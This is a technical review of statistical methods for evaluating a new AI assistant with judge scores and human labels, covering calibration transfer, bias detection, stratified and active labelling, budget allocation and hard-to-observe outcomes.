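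Landesberg and Narayan compared the calibration with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of Arena answers, where the outcome was which answer people preferred. The first answer won about 51% of the test pairs. When they fitted the calibration on data where it won 30% of the time, the estimate was 0.14 too low, and at 70% it was 0.14 too high. The error was therefore about 70% of the mismatch in win rates. The Rogan–Gladen correction had a mean bias under 0.007 throughout, but it was much less precise. In a related comparison on three policies, without this mismatch, its 95% intervals extended 0.136 to either side of the estimate, compared with 0.015 for the calibration.

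This experiment suits the Rogan–Gladen correction because changing the mix of wins and losses in the calibration data doesn't change the judge's error rates. A real new policy may change both the mix and the error rates. If the share of good answers changes and the judge is imperfect, the error rates and the outcomes at each verdict cannot both stay the same, so at least one of the two methods relies on a false assumption. With labels from the new policy, there is no need to choose between these assumptions. Chen and colleagues prove that, when the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population, correcting for the average residual has a smaller variance in large samples than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

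### Reusing a calibration for other models

Ordinary upgrades to an agent can change a judge's error rates considerably. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, studied 35 public submissions of one coding agent, including 20 pairs of successive versions. The submissions differ mainly in their underlying language model. Each version attempted 250 real software issues from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses each project's own tests to determine success, and three judges assessed the resulting code without running it. In 32 of the 60 combinations of judge and version pair, Li found a detectable error due to the judge treating the two versions differently. In eight comparisons, a judge's assessments indicated an improvement that the test results couldn't establish.

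Comparing versions by the judges' raw verdicts gave an error of 3.8 percentage points. Correcting the new version's result with the old version's error rates raised the error to 19.5 points. Li shows algebraically how this can happen. If the judge accepts a share δ more of the new outputs than the old error rates imply, the Rogan–Gladen correction is wrong by δ/J. With δ = 0.04 and J = 0.40, that is an error of ten points. Estimating the error rates from few labels adds noise, which the correction also divides by J. The plug-in estimate understates real changes, but it doesn't amplify δ, because it multiplies δ by the difference between its predictions for accepted and rejected outputs, which is at most 1.

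The judges accepted failed code more often when the agent was more capable. Li found the same pattern with eight configurations of another agent, OpenHands, though on the same 250 issues. Perhaps stronger models make more convincing mistakes. A better model also produces more correct code, which raises the chance that accepted code is correct, so the two effects may partly cancel. When Li tested customer-service agents, one judge reversed a nine-point difference between two agents because it penalised a procedural habit that had no effect on the official result.

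*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on exam questions with known answers from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The table shows Gemma's actual lead over Qwen in accuracy and three methods' estimates of that lead. "Shared" means that the judge's error rates for both models were estimated from one set of labels. "Own labels" means a version of prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model.

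| Subject and judge | True lead | Raw verdicts | Shared Rogan–Gladen | Own labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.009 |
| Maths, Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 |
| Biology, Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | +0.149 |
| Biology, Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | +0.137 |

In biology, the shared correction put the wrong model well ahead, with 95% intervals that excluded zero. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's biology answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and the difference between them, which would have made the problem clear in biology but not in maths. There, the intervals for the difference in J included zero, yet the shared correction still favoured the wrong model with intervals that excluded zero. Using separate labels for each model put the right one ahead in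 biology but overstated its lead almost threefold.

Li and Fiedler both study yes-or-no verdicts, so their numbers don't apply directly to a curve fitted to a continuous score. But both show that a verdict's meaning can change between models, even models not built to fail. *Human-Anchored Inference for Ranking New Models with Large Language Model Judges* (2026) tries to predict such changes from measurable features of a new model's answers. Its main simulations assume the judge's bias is a linear function of three features, which may make it easier to predict than it is in practice.

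Teams sometimes rescore a fixed set of old labelled outputs to check that a judge still works. This detects changes in the judge, for example after its provider updates it. Li points out that it can't detect the judge's errors on the new policy's outputs, because none of those outputs are in the set.

### Reusing a calibration for other tasks

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, fitted calibrations on one kind of task and applied them to another. They tested 1,176 transfers, using 13 judges and eight tasks, including arithmetic, coding and summarising. One method was *Platt scaling*, which fits a logistic curve with two parameters. When fitted on another task, it made the judge's probabilities less accurate than the raw scores in 34% of the 448 transfers in the main group. *Temperature scaling*, which has one parameter, did so in only 9% of transfers when fitted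 on 16 labels from the new task.

That comparison overstates the value of the new labels because it also changes the calibration method. When the method was held fixed, 16 new labels reduced the harm rate from 34% to 12% with Platt scaling and from 13% to 9% with temperature scaling. Much of the gain therefore comes from using a simpler curve. But the main group's raw scores were poor and easy to improve on. For four stronger judges with better raw scores, Platt scaling fitted on another task did harm in 55% of transfers.

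*Human-Residual Steering* (2026) transferred calibrations between seven benchmarks on which people rate answers in five categories. The transferred calibrations beat the raw judge on average but did much worse than calibrations fitted locally. For the paper's own method, the average error score was 0.850 after transfer and 0.473 when fitted on the benchmark itself. The simplest method tested, which recalibrates only the judge's output, had the lowest error score after transfer, at 0.732. On three benchmarks where the paper varied the number of labels, this method's score with 100 local labels was within 0.011 of its score with all the local labels.

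### How small a bias the test can detect

A calibration can pass because it is right or because there are too few labels to show that it is wrong. With m labels and a residual standard deviation of σ, the smallest bias that a test at the 5% level detects 80% of the time is about

(1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√m.

The table assumes σ = 0.3 and ignores uncertainty in the calibration itself. The third column uses the stricter threshold for testing four policies.

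| Labels | Detectable bias | Detectable bias, four policies | Chance of detecting a bias of 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 8% |
| 200 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.032 | 56% |
| 1,760 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 80% |

With the 50 to 200 labels that Landesberg and Narayan suggest, the test detects large failures but usually misses a bias of 0.02, the size of difference their default thresholds are meant for. Residuals of yes-or-no outcomes often vary more, and if σ is 0.4, detecting a bias of 0.02 takes about 3,100 labels.

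*When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* found the same problem in an email-marketing experiment with 64,000 customers. The surrogate index was off by 25% of the true effect, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect only 7% of the time. A test that compared the index with a label-corrected estimate flagged the error in 11% of the random splits of the data. The paper concludes that such a test can warn of a problem but can't certify that there is none.

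A more informative report gives the confidence interval for the mean residual. With 200 labels and a mean residual of zero, the interval runs from −0.04 to 0.04, so the estimate could still be wrong by more than the 0.02 at issue. The team would need about 860 labels to bring the interval within ±0.02, even if the mean residual were exactly zero. The current version of *CJE* grades a test on held-out labels as passed, failed or inconclusive, and marks a borrowed calibration as "NOT_CHECKED" until somebody runs the test. This is better than treating every failure to reject as a pass.

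Requiring proof that a borrowed calibration fails before rejecting it isn't practical either. Afrin and Shihab devised a rule that rejects a calibration only when the labels show, with 95% confidence, that its average error exceeds a set tolerance. The rule assumes nothing about the shape of the data. In simulations with a tolerance of 0.10 and 1,024 labels from each task, it rejected 13% of the calibrations whose average error exceeded the tolerance.

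### Residuals by score range

The mean residual can be zero while the calibration is wrong at every score. In an extreme example from Afrin and Shihab, half of the outputs score 0.25 and half score 0.75. On the old task, each score equals the chance that the output is correct. On the new task, the two chances are reversed. The average outcome is 0.5 on both tasks and the mean residual is zero, but every prediction on the new task is off by 0.5.

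Passing this calibration on a test of the mean is correct if the team only needs the policy's average outcome on the same population of inputs. But the team may also use the curve to choose between answers, compare groups of customers or evaluate the next version, and the errors no longer cancel in those uses. Suppose the new assistant's outcomes are 0.06 above the calibration curve for scores up to 0.80 and 0.14 below it for higher scores. If 30% of answers score above 0.80, the errors cancel. If the next version has the same errors but 60% of its answers score above 0.80, its estimated average outcome is 0.06 too high.

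Landesberg and Narayan suggest checking the residuals in ten score bins. With 200 labels, each bin has about 20, and after allowing for ten tests, the check is likely to detect only a bias of about 0.25 or more within a bin. A few wide bins work better, provided the scores outside the reference data have their own bin. The table shows 200 random labels of the new assistant's answers under three illustrative failures, again with σ = 0.3.

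| Score | Labels | Standard error | Unfamiliar scores | Changed meaning | Errors that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.70 | 48 | 0.043 | 0 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 92 | 0.031 | 0 | −0.09 | +0.06 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 60 | 0.039 | −0.30 | −0.09 | −0.14 |
| **All** | **200** | **0.021** | **−0.09** | **−0.09** | **0** |

The overall mean residual can't distinguish the first two failures and doesn't detect the third. The bins show that the first can be fixed with labels on outputs scoring above 0.80, while the second requires refitting the whole curve. Binning also makes a concentrated error easier to detect. In the first case, the mean residual above 0.80 is almost eight standard errors from zero, compared with about four for the overall mean.

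## Designing the data collection so that it covers the new policy

Testing the calibration requires labels on the new policy's outputs, and the team can choose which outputs to label. That choice can matter more than the number of labels. Suppose the company buys 10,000 more ratings of the old assistant's answers. The calibration becomes very precise for scores between 0.20 and 0.80, but none of the new ratings is for an answer scoring above 0.80. Without further assumptions, the new assistant's value could therefore still be anywhere between 0.42 and 0.72.

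Now suppose the specialists instead rate 100 answers picked at random from the new assistant's 600 that score above 0.80. Assume the outcomes have a standard deviation of 0.45, which is close to the maximum of about 0.5 on a 0-to-1 scale. The mean of the 100 ratings then has a standard error of 0.045. These answers are 30% of the total, so their contribution to the policy value has a standard error of 0.30 × 0.045, or about 0.014. Combining this with the standard error of 0.007 from the in-range answers gives a total of about 0.015. If μ_out is 0.40, the estimate will be close to 0.54, with a 95% interval of about 0.51 to 0.57. The whole interval is below the old assistant's 0.58, so these 100 ratings are enough to show that the new assistant does worse, which 10,000 labels outside this score range could not do.

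This calculation trusts the calibration for scores up to 0.80, and no label above 0.80 can reveal an error there. Landesberg and Narayan list the condition that a labelling plan has to meet:

P(labelled | prompt, answer, score) > 0 wherever the team will apply the calibration.

They also require that the decision to label doesn't depend on the outcome, given the prompt, answer and score. Specialists who skip answers they find confusing would violate this, since those answers are probably worse than others with the same score. A positive chance of being labelled can still be too small to be useful. If each answer had a 1 in 1,000 chance, the 600 answers above 0.80 would yield 0.6 labels on average.

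### Setting the label counts

A plan that meets the condition has five steps:

1. Run the new policy on a sample of inputs and score every output.
2. Divide the outputs into score regions, keeping scores outside the reference data in regions of their own.
3. Decide how many labels each region gets.
4. Pick that many outputs at random within each region, and record each output's chance of being picked.
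5. Weight the labels by those chances when estimating the policy value.

The third step has a classical solution called *Neyman allocation*, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. Let region h contain a share W_h of the new outputs, with outcomes that have a standard deviation of σ_h. If the region gets m_h labels, it contributes W_h²σ_h²/m_h to the variance of the estimate. One more label there reduces the variance by about W_h²σ_h²/m_h². The best split makes this reduction equal in all regions, since otherwise moving a label would help. With m labels in total, that gives

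m_h = m × W_h σ_h / Σ W_j σ_j.

*Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) notes that this split is optimal when the standard deviations are known. For the new assistant, the old labels suggest a standard deviation of about 0.25 inside the range but provide no estimate above it, so the team might cautiously assume 0.45 there. With 200 labels, the split is as follows.

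| Score | Share of new answers | Assumed σ | Share × σ | Neyman labels | Proportional labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40–0.70 | 24% | 0.25 | 0.060 | 39 | 48 |
| 0.70–0.80 | 46% | 0.25 | 0.115 | 74 | 92 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 30% | 0.45 | 0.135 | 87 | 60 |

If the assumed values are right, the standard error is 0.0219 with Neyman allocation and 0.0229 with labels in proportion to each region's share, so Neyman allocation saves about 17 labels. A wrong guess can waste far more. Suppose the team thinks that answers scoring above 0.80 are almost all good and assumes a standard deviation of 0.10 there. That region then gets only 29 labels, and if the true standard deviation is 0.45, the standard error rises to 0.028. A proportional split would have achieved the same standard error with 130 labels in total, without requiring the team to guess the standard deviations.

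The team could also put all 200 labels above 0.80 and rely on the old calibration for the rest. The standard error would drop to about 0.012, but the estimate could again be biased if the old calibration is wrong for the new policy at scores of 0.80 or below. Spreading the labels reduces precision somewhat but makes the estimate valid whether or not the old calibration holds for the new policy.

### Weighting by the chance of being labelled

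Under Neyman allocation, 43.5% of the labels come from answers scoring above 0.80, which make up only 30% of the new assistant's answers. If those answers have a mean outcome of 0.40 and the others 0.60, a plain average of the labels is about 0.51 instead of the true 0.54. To correct this, the team divides each labelled residual by the output's chance of being labelled, π:

V̂ = average over all scored outputs of [f(S) + (ξ/π) × (Y − f(S))],

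where ξ is 1 if the output has a label and 0 otherwise. Each of the 600 answers above 0.80 has a chance of 87/600, or 0.145, so one labelled answer stands for 6.9 answers. With the mean residual of −0.30 from the previous section, the 87 weighted residuals add up to about −180, or −0.09 per scored answer, which moves the estimate from 0.63 to 0.54.

The estimate is unbiased for any f as long as π is above zero for every output, because ξ/π then averages 1. Where π is zero, the correction never applies and any error in f(S) remains, as it did with doubly robust estimation for scores above 0.80. The weights ξ/π are still much more reliable than importance weights, because the team chose π and knows it exactly.

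Once the team has collected labels within narrow score regions, the old calibration adds little to this estimate, because f(S) hardly varies inside a region. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured how little it adds, using three collections of human preferences between answers and the answers, with cited evidence, that 19 systems gave to the same 1,000 questions. People had already rated everything, so the researchers could hide the ratings, reveal only those that a method selected, and compare its estimate with the average of all the ratings.

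Dividing the items into ten regions by score and labelling a quarter of each region reduced the mean squared error on the preference data by 7% to 38%, compared with labelling a quarter of all items at random. For one question-answering system, the reduction was about two-thirds. Adding the best possible linear correction based on the score reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. Using fewer regions can work better when there are few labels. With 100 labels on one dataset, five regions for each of four task types worked better than ten, which left 30 of the 40 regions with two labels each.

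### Labelling where the predictions are unsure

*Active statistical inference* sets a separate labelling chance for every output. Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, use the weighted estimate above and show that its variance is

(1/n) × (Var(Y) + E[(Y − f)² × (1/π − 1)]).

Labels are most useful where the prediction error is large. The best probability of labelling an output is proportional to the typical size of its error, √E[(Y − f)² | x]. This is Neyman allocation with each output treated as its own region. Nobody knows the errors in advance, so the method uses an estimate of their typical size, u(x). For numerical outcomes, u(x) comes from a second model trained to predict the size of the error. For yes-or-no outcomes with a predicted probability q, u(x) is 2 × min(q, 1 − q), which is largest when q is 0.5.

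Zrnic and Candès calculated how many fewer labels the method needed to reach the same interval width. They compared it with random labelling that used no predictions and with random labelling that used the same predictions.

| Quantity estimated | Saving against no predictions | Saving against the same predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of Joe Biden's messaging | over 85% | about 25% |
| Approval of Donald Trump's messaging | over 70% | about 25% |
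| Relation of age to income | about 80% | over 60% |
| Link between two protein properties | over 75% | 20–25% |

Only the last column measures the benefit of choosing which cases to label. The figures in the middle column are also too favorable for the surveys and the income data, because the researchers trained the predictive model on half of all the available data and didn't count those labels. A team with a new assistant has no comparable set of labels for training, because its old labels come from another policy.

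The method can go wrong in exactly the region where the labels are missing. Suppose the team reads the judge's score as the probability that an answer is good. An answer scoring 0.98 then has an uncertainty of 0.04 and one scoring 0.60 has 0.80, so the first is 20 times less likely to get a label, although nobody has ever checked a score of 0.98. Zrnic and Candès protect against this by mixing in uniform labelling:

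π_mixed = (1 − τ) × π + τ × (labels available / outputs scored).

With 200 labels for 2,000 answers and τ = 0.5, every answer has at least a 5% chance of being labelled, so no weight exceeds 20. Active labelling did worse than uniform labelling when the model was trained on only ten examples and never updated. When the model was retrained after every 100 responses, active labelling saved about 30% to 35% over uniform labelling.

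Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, use data to choose the mixture of active and uniform labelling. They estimate the prediction errors, compute the variance that each mixture would give, and pick the mixture with the lowest worst-case variance when the error estimates can be wrong by up to a set limit. For the version that doesn't allow for wrong error estimates, they prove that in large samples the final estimate is at least as precise as under purely active or uniform labelling, provided that the team learns the best mixture accurately enough. The team can't learn this for scores above 0.80 until it has collected some labels there, so it has to spread the first batch by a simpler rule.

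*Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) relates the chance of labelling to the uncertainty by a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and chooses the curve that minimises the variance of the estimate. When the goal is to compare groups, this method assigns extra labels to small groups, whose averages are otherwise noisy. Ma and Candès used chest X-rays to estimate how much more common an enlarged heart is in patients over 40 than in younger patients. The effective sample size, which is the number of randomly chosen labels that would give the same precision, was nearly three times the number of labels they collected. Part of that gain again comes from using predictions at all.

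### Whether the refinements pay

Liu and colleagues' comparison suggests that simple stratification by score provides much of the benefit of active labelling. With about 250 labels per question-answering system, the robust method of Li and colleagues, adapted to a fixed set of answers, beat its own version with uniform sampling for 18 of the 19 systems. It beat proportional labelling within ten score regions for only four systems, and a version of Zrnic and Candès's method beat proportional labelling for seven. Savings measured against random labelling are therefore little help in deciding whether to replace a simple stratified sample.

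Using the judge's confidence to assign unequal numbers of labels to score regions was also risky. Liu and colleagues found that this reduced the squared error for 13 of the 19 systems, by up to 49.5%, but raised it by 71.7% for one. In that system's top score region, the judge's confidence was near its maximum, so the rule cut the number of labels from 25 to five, but people accepted only 77% of the answers there. Collecting too few labels where the judge is overconfident is the most worrying mistake for a new policy with unusually high scores.

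A small pilot can replace such guesses with measured variation, but it can also make a region look less varied than it is. Suppose 77% of answers in a region are good and the team labels five of them first. There is a 27% chance that all five are good. If they are, the region seems to have no variation and gets few further labels, so the first five make its average too high. Liu and colleagues found that averaging pilot and later labels together caused biases of up to 1.8 percentage points. Label counts halfway between the pilot's recommendation and the judge's gave smaller errors than the judge's counts alone for 17 of the 19 systems, but for only one of eight preference comparisons. Their 95% intervals contained the true value in only 88% to 94% of runs.

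Zrnic and Candès's sequential method avoids this bias. It lets the team update both the predictions and the labelling rule as labels arrive, as long as the team fixes each output's chance of being labelled before seeing its outcome and divides by that chance afterwards. Each term in the estimate then has the correct expected value, given the data collected before it.

More precise estimates also don't guarantee better choices between policies. With 250 labels per system, confidence-based label counts improved the estimates for most of the 19 systems, but the best system was picked less often, in 97.2% of runs compared with 99.1% for proportional counts. With 100 labels, the rates were 85.8% and 89.9%. For the two assistants, proportional labels in a few score regions are a sensible default, perhaps with some extra labels above 0.80.

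### Dividing the budget between scores and labels

A team also has to decide how many outputs to score and how many to label. Landesberg and Narayan derive a *square-root rule* for this. With n scored outputs and m labels, they approximate the variance of the estimate as

σ_eval²/n + σ_cal²/m,

where the first term comes from the limited number of scored outputs and the second from the uncertainty in the calibration. A score costs c_S and a label costs c_Y. At the best split, an extra dollar reduces the variance equally whether it buys scores or labels, so σ_eval²/(c_S n²) = σ_cal²/(c_Y m²). Rearranging gives

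m/n = √(c_S/c_Y) × (σ_cal/σ_eval).

In their example, a label costs about 16 times as much as a score, so c_S/c_Y is about 0.064. With 1,000 scored answers and 50 labels, the calibration accounted for 90% of the variance, which implies a ratio σ_cal²/σ_eval² of (0.90 × 50)/(0.10 × 1,000) = 0.45. The rule gives √0.064 × √0.45 ≈ 0.17, so the team should label about 17% of the answers instead of 5%. They defend the 5% as a way to save money, but the same budget would have paid for about 488 scores and 83 labels, with a variance 25% lower.

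An equivalent rule that is easier to check is that the calibration's share of the variance should equal the labels' share of the spending. In the example those shares were 90% and 44%, so there were clearly too few labels. If one calibration is used for several policies, scoring costs more and the best labelled fraction rises with the square root of the number of policies.

The formula has no term for where the labels come from. If they all come from the old assistant, σ_cal²/m still shrinks towards zero as m grows, but the estimate for the new assistant stays wrong by 0.09, and the formula omits the squared bias of 0.0081. The gap in coverage can even lower the recommended number of labels, because estimating σ_cal by refitting the calibration on parts of the data understates the uncertainty above 0.80, just as the bootstrap does.

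The rule is sound once every score region has labels from the new policy. With Neyman allocation, σ_cal is the sum of W_h σ_h, which is 0.31 here. σ_eval is roughly the standard deviation of the regions' mean outcomes, or about 0.09 if the means are 0.60 inside the old range and 0.40 above it. If a specialist's rating costs 1,000 times as much as a score, the rule gives √(1/1,000) × 0.31/0.09, or about 11 labels per 100 scored answers. The 200 labels for 2,000 scored answers are close to that, at 10 per 100.

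### Collecting data before the new policy exists

The company can collect data for evaluating future assistants while the old one is still in use. In *randomised exploration*, the system handles a small random share ε of requests differently, for example with other instructions or another model. If ε is 5%, then 10,000 requests produce 500 exploratory answers. If 30% of those score above 0.80, the company gets 150 outcomes in a score range that the old assistant never reached. If the exploratory answers are 0.10 worse on average, the average across the whole service falls by only 0.005. Yahoo went further and chose articles at random for an hour, and Khan and colleagues used the data from that hour to check their bounds.

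Exploration also limits the importance weights. The records now come from the mixture (1 − ε) × π₀ + ε × π_e, where π_e is the exploratory policy. The mixture produces every output at least ε times as often as π_e does, so no weight for evaluating π_e can exceed 1/ε, or 20 in this case. A later policy benefits only as far as its outputs resemble those of π_e. When specialists supply the labels, they can rate exploratory answers that no customer sees. Live exploration is necessary when the outcome is a customer action, such as renewing a subscription.

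Best-of-n selection easily fills the score range, but the answers it selects may be worse than unselected answers with the same score. Labeling answers from a deliberately varied set of policies is therefore better, including some answers selected for their scores and some written to be flattering or long.

Variety also lets the team measure how much the calibration error differs between policies. Suppose the team labels 100 answers from each of ten assistants instead of 1,000 from one, and finds that the calibration's true mean error varies between assistants with a standard deviation of 0.05. For an eleventh assistant of a similar kind, the error will probably lie within about 0.12 of the average, and the team can predict this before labeling any of that assistant's answers. The range is wide, but the team couldn't estimate the spread at all from a thousand labels on a single assistant.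 The range doesn't apply to an assistant trained against the judge if none of the ten was.

Hartog and colleagues use such variety at DoorDash. Their method treats each past experiment as one data point and learns to predict an experiment's effect on day 55 from its effects during the first 20 days. It fits the prediction only on the past experiments whose early effects are most similar to the new one's. This relaxes comparability, since not every past experiment has to behave like the new one. But the method always uses a fixed number of nearest experiments, however much their early effects differ from the new one's, and it assumes that the new experiment comes from the same population as the old ones. A team using it should check how close the nearest experiments are before relying on the result.

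Another approach is to change the policy in small steps and label some answers at each step. If at most 5% of each new version's answers fall outside the labelled range, the estimate can be at most 0.035 too high before labelling, as in the discussion of the 5% gate. With 25 labels in the new region, that region contributes a standard error of 0.05 × 0.45/√25, or 0.0045. The calibration refitted with these labels is then the starting point for the next step.

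A slow decline can go unnoticed when each update is small. If the calibration overrates each version by 0.01 more than the one before, a test with 200 labels will nearly always miss the change, but the error will reach 0.10 after ten versions. The team should collect some labels at random across the whole score range at every step, and compare each version with both the previous version and the original assistant.

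### Outcomes that are late, dangerous or hard to judge

Some outcomes arrive too late for any of these designs. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* describes an email campaign that customers join evenly over four weeks, with an outcome that takes two weeks to observe. After t weeks, for t between 2 and 4, the share of enrolled customers with a known outcome is (t − 2)/t, which is 20% at 2.5 weeks and 50% at 4 weeks. Those customers joined earliest, so they are not a random sample. In the paper's simulations, even label-corrected estimates failed when the campaign's effect changed during enrolment.

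If the decision comes before any outcome is known, the prediction model has to come from an earlier group of customers, so the estimate again depends on the comparability assumption. The paper advises retraining on current labels whenever possible. A company that replaces its assistant every three months and waits a year for the outcome can never do this, because the labels that arrive today describe an assistant from four versions ago. It can release each version early to a small random group of customers, which gains a few weeks. It can also choose an intermediate outcome, such as whether a customer asks for help again within a month, and use the older versions' labels to study how well it predicts the final outcome.

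Other labels would be unethical to collect. If an assistant's answer might lead someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the company can't send it to customers just to record the outcome. A pharmacist can rate the answer without it being sent, but that rating is another proxy, and the company needs evidence of how it relates to actual harm. If such answers make up 2% of the total, leaving them unlabelled widens the assumption-free interval by only 0.02, but this is reassuring only if the 0-to-1 scale captures how bad the worst outcome is. Blocking these answers is often better, because the company then evaluates a policy that never sends them.

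The hardest case is an output that labellers can rate but not judge correctly. Specialists who have only seen ordinary answers may reject an unfamiliar solution that works, or accept an argument whose flaw they can't find. If they rate answers with scores above 0.80 too low by 0.10, the estimated policy value is 0.03 too low however many labels are collected, and more labels shrink the confidence interval around the wrong value. Landesberg and Narayan treat the match between the labels and the quality people care about as a separate assumption, which statistics can't verify and experts in the subject have to assess.

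A team can test its labellers by planting errors in strong answers and counting how many they catch. If they miss 40% of the planted errors, their approval of similarly strong answers is weak evidence that those answers are correct. A high catch rate is less informative, because a more capable system may make mistakes that nobody would think to plant. Where the team can check outcomes without human judgement, for instance by running a program's tests, it can also measure whether the labels become less accurate as the proxy score rises.
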